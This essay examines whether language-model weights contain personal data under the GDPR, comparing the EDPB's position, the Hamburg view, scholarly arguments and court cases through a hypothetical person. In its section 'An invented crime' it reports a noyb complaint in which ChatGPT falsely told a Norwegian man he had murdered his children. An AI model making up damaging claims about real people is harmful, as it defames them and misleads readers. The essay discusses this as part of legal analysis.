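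The form of storage does not matter under this test. The EDPB describes personal data as "absorbed" in the parameters and accepts that the output may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. The EDPB also expects the developer to provide the evidence, and a developer whose documents do not show that its measures worked may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone. Passing tests against known attacks shows only that the model resists those attacks.

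Many of the models in the experiments on personal data would fail this standard, including GPT-J, which leaked hundreds of real email addresses. The EDPB also counts direct access to the model, so when the weights are published, the possible means of extracting personal data include reading the hidden states.

The EDPB never treats a model as anonymous if it was designed to supply personal data about people in its training set. Its examples are a model that imitates someone's voice and a model meant to reply with training data when asked about a specific person. A general chatbot arguably belongs in this group too if its developer expects it to answer questions about politicians and actors.

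The anonymity test covers every person in the training data, so one extractable phone number is enough to make a model non-anonymous. But Vinkelaar's right to erasure covers only data about her. A model could easily contain personal data about thousands of celebrities but none that she has a right to have erased.

The Swiss law firm VISCHER argues in *Language models with and without personal data* (2024) that the answer also depends on the perspective of the people who write the prompts and see the output. On this view, a model that a company uses only to summarise its own contracts might contain no personal data about Vinkelaar for that company, even if the same weights do contain such data when used in a public chatbot.

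### Two responses to the database comparison

Nolte and colleagues side with the EDPB and give four reasons for rejecting the Hamburg position. The GDPR applies to information in any format, including a JPEG or MP3 file that nobody can read directly. Unlike a statistical report, a model can answer a question about a named individual. Inaccurate data can still be personal, just as a blurred photograph may still identify someone. Finally, they used MEMIT to change GPT-J's answer about the last name of the US president from "Trump" to "Macron", and they say this shows that the model stores personal data which people can edit.

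The first three reasons are convincing as points of law. The fourth is weaker, because Hase and colleagues showed that editing layers with no special connection to a fact can still change the model's answer. Nolte and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence in that the edited model still answered "Trump" when they reworded the question. They chose a president to avoid exposing a less well-known person and say that the argument works for anyone's data, but there is much less evidence that models hold facts about ordinary people.

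They also read the EDPB's opinion as implying that most models must count as personal data. The EDPB did not say this, but it requires a model to be anonymous with respect to every individual in the training set, which is hard for a large model to achieve.

For the right of access, they suggest that developers query the model with structured prompts, or prompts the person proposes, and report the answers it gives consistently. The developer would have to explain that a complete extraction is impossible and that the answers may be invented. But a model can also guess consistently, so the developer might send someone like Vinkelaar a list of guesses and describe it as her data.

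Stout (2026), in *LLMs Are Not Databases*, argues the other side for the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation. Stout defines memorisation as verbatim or near-verbatim reproduction and stresses that it is rare. In recent tests, leading models continued about 1–4% of training passages word for word. In a study of several open models, between 0.03% and 1.4% of outputs contained recoverable training text. The people most at risk are those whose information is repeated many times online. A plausible statement made up by a model is not evidence of a leak.

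Stout is right that a model has no record of Vinkelaar that someone could look up. But the rates don't measure what the EDPB asks about. If one output in 1,000 contains somebody's phone number, that is a problem for the number's owner, even if the average person has little to fear. One of the figures is also misleading. Stout reports that researchers confirmed 604 verbatim extractions in over 600,000 texts from GPT-2, or about 0.1%, but the researchers checked only 1,800 of those texts, which they had selected as likely candidates, so the true total could be much higher.

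The narrow definition of memorisation also leaves out most personal associations. Stout acknowledges that a model can make statements about an identifiable person without copying any text, but focuses on what outputs disclose rather than what the parameters hold. This focus suits US federal law, which mostly regulates particular organisations and what they do with data. The main health privacy statute, for example, covers healthcare providers, health plans and their business partners, and does not apply to a developer merely because its training text mentioned someone's illness. None of the federal statutes in the brief treats weights as records. This is consistent with the EDPB's position, because the GDPR regulates storing personal data as well as disclosing it.

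### Song lyrics in the weights

A German court has considered a similar question in copyright law. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, because simple prompts produced recognisable passages, and that this amounted to copying. The court held that this was so even though the lyrics existed only as probabilities spread over the parameters. The judgment was open to appeal when issued.

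The ruling rejects an argument much like Hamburg's, although it does not decide anything under the GDPR. The court did not need to know which weights held the lyrics. Its reasoning applies well to verbatim memorisation of personal data, such as a model that recites the newsletter. It is less convincing for a birthplace, because a model could easily guess "Delft" but is very unlikely to produce a whole verse by coincidence.

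### Learned or guessed?

The EDPB addressed this difference in July 2026 in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover all kinds of data, including AI models. The guidelines would replace advice from 2014. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October 2026.

One of its criteria for anonymity is that nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful inference about a person. A specific inference concerns one identifiable person. A meaningful inference must also be liable to affect that person's rights or interests, and it must depend on the data rather than on what could be inferred from general knowledge or facts about the wider population. For example, someone who reads that green is a popular colour might infer that Connor likes green. The conclusion about Connor is personal data, but the statement about green is not.

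By the same reasoning, a model's answer should be considered separately from its weights. If a model says that Vinkelaar was born in Delft, that answer is personal data no matter how the model produced it. If the model guessed from her surname, its weights resemble the statement about green, but if it learned her birthplace from the newsletter, the answer depends on her data, which is evidence that the model is not anonymous.

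The EDPB describes three ways to tell whether an inference about a person depends on that person's records. The best is to trace how the model makes the inference. If the process is too opaque, one can produce a second version of the model from the same data without the person's records and see whether it still makes the inference. If neither is possible, one can show that general knowledge would have been enough to make it.

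For a language model, the second method means retraining it without Vinkelaar's two documents. Suppose the original model gives "Delft" a probability of 12%. If the retrained model gives it 11%, the answer was mostly a guess. If the retrained model gives it 1%, the original model had learned it from her documents. Retraining for one person is impractical, so a developer would probably use something closer to the third method and compare her with people who have similar names, as WikiMem does.

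The reliability of an inference also matters. In another EDPB example, someone infers the salaries of a company's employees from a dataset but gets only one right with significant confidence, and cannot tell which one. The EDPB does not count this as a successful identification. A developer could argue the same about private people, since users usually can't distinguish the few facts a model has learned about them from its guesses. The argument would not apply to a fact that the model consistently gets right for a recognisable group of people, such as celebrities' birthdays.

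The table applies the two main positions to Vinkelaar. The EDPB column combines the 2024 opinion with the draft guidelines, which could still change.

| What happens | Hamburg: do the weights contain her data? | EDPB: do the weights contain her data? |
|---|---|---|
| The model recites the newsletter's sentence about her | No | Yes, if a suitable prompt takes only reasonable effort |
| The model answers "Delft" because of the newsletter | No | Probably, if the answer is reliable enough |
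| The model guesses "Delft" from her surname | No | No |
| The model never says "Delft", but a tool recovers the learned fact from its hidden states | No | Yes, if someone is reasonably likely to use such a tool |

### What could localisation change?

Neither position requires anyone to find the weights that hold a fact. Under the EDPB's test, a birthplace spread over a billion weights counts as personal data if someone can extract it, so a developer cannot defend itself by saying that the fact has no specific location in the model. Finding a location would still be useful as evidence. If researchers identified a few weights that, when changed, altered the birthplace the model gives for Vinkelaar and little else, they would have something close to the targeted link that Hamburg says is missing. They could also trace the inference, which is the EDPB's preferred kind of proof. Current causal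 tracing would not be enough, because it cannot distinguish a learned fact from a guess.

The EDPB warns that data can stop being anonymous as methods of identifying people improve, and it expects AI agents to make such methods cheaper. A better interpretability tool for reading facts from hidden states could therefore turn a published, anonymous model into personal data, even if its weights had not changed.

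Knowing where a model stores a fact would probably matter most for erasure. Nolte and colleagues argue that practical difficulty does not cancel a legal right, and they are probably correct, since Article 17 contains no general exception for data that is hard to delete. But a developer may not have to find the weights that store the fact. Under the 2024 opinion, the GDPR no longer applies to a model's operation once the model is anonymous. By the same logic, editing a different layer might be enough if nobody could recover the fact afterwards, but with current edits people often can. Knowing where the fact is stored would make lasting deletion easier and reduce the damage to facts about other people.

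It is unclear whether a filter would satisfy the law. Nolte and colleagues think some providers might be able to filter the output instead of changing the model. The EDPB accepts that such measures can make it harder to obtain data through queries, but notes that they may do nothing to prevent direct extraction. Users of a hosted model can only query it, but the company still has the weights and could switch off the filter. The EDPB's draft guidelines do not settle the question, because their scope excludes the interpretation of existing erasure duties.

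A model's design could also matter. Under the draft guidelines, all of a dataset that mixes personal and anonymous data counts as personal unless the two kinds are handled separately. A company can split a database into two tables, but it cannot split feed-forward layers this way, because thousands of facts share the same neurons. Separate handling might be possible in a model that kept facts about people in their own component.

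The EDPB would also like developers to deal with much of the problem before training, using measures that do not require knowing where a model stores facts. Its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft from July, suggest excluding websites that typically contain certain kinds of personal data, filtering what remains, and deleting or anonymising personal data as soon as possible. They also recommend using reliable sources and timestamps to keep the data accurate. A developer who followed this advice might have skipped the old school page.

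### An invented crime

The right to rectification raises a different difficulty, because a false statement may never have been in the training data. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb has brought two complaints against OpenAI about this. The first, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could block it only by also blocking other information about the person. Nolte and colleagues cite the case as an early test of whether developers must comply with requests for access and rectification.

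The second complaint, in March 2025, concerned a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped giving this answer after OpenAI added web search, but noyb objected that the false information might still be in the model.

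The output named the man and made a false claim about him, so even Hamburg would treat it as personal data, and he does not need to prove that the model itself contains any. The real details suggest that the model may have learned something about him or picked up clues from the conversation. It probably assembled the murders from general patterns in crime reporting, in which case there is no stored fact to locate and delete. Rewriting a fact with ROME would not be a natural remedy either, because there is no single correct answer to replace the story. OpenAI could filter claims about him, train the model to decline questions about him, or have it rely on search results, and would then have to check that the story did not return in other wordings.

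### A proposed change to the definition

The law may also change. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would have stated that information is not personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if another organisation can. In their *Digital Omnibus* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this change, saying it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

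National governments have since decided against changing the definition of personal data. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names with codes that only someone with additional information can reverse. The Council still has to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament. The campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments proposed by members of the Parliament. Until the two institutions agree and the new law takes effect, the existing definition applies.

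Even the Commission's version might not have settled the dispute over weights. It concerned who can identify a person, and a model that completes "Teodora Vinkelaar was born in" with "Delft" identifies her to anyone who reads the sentence. The proposal did not address Hamburg's objection that the weights do not relate to her.
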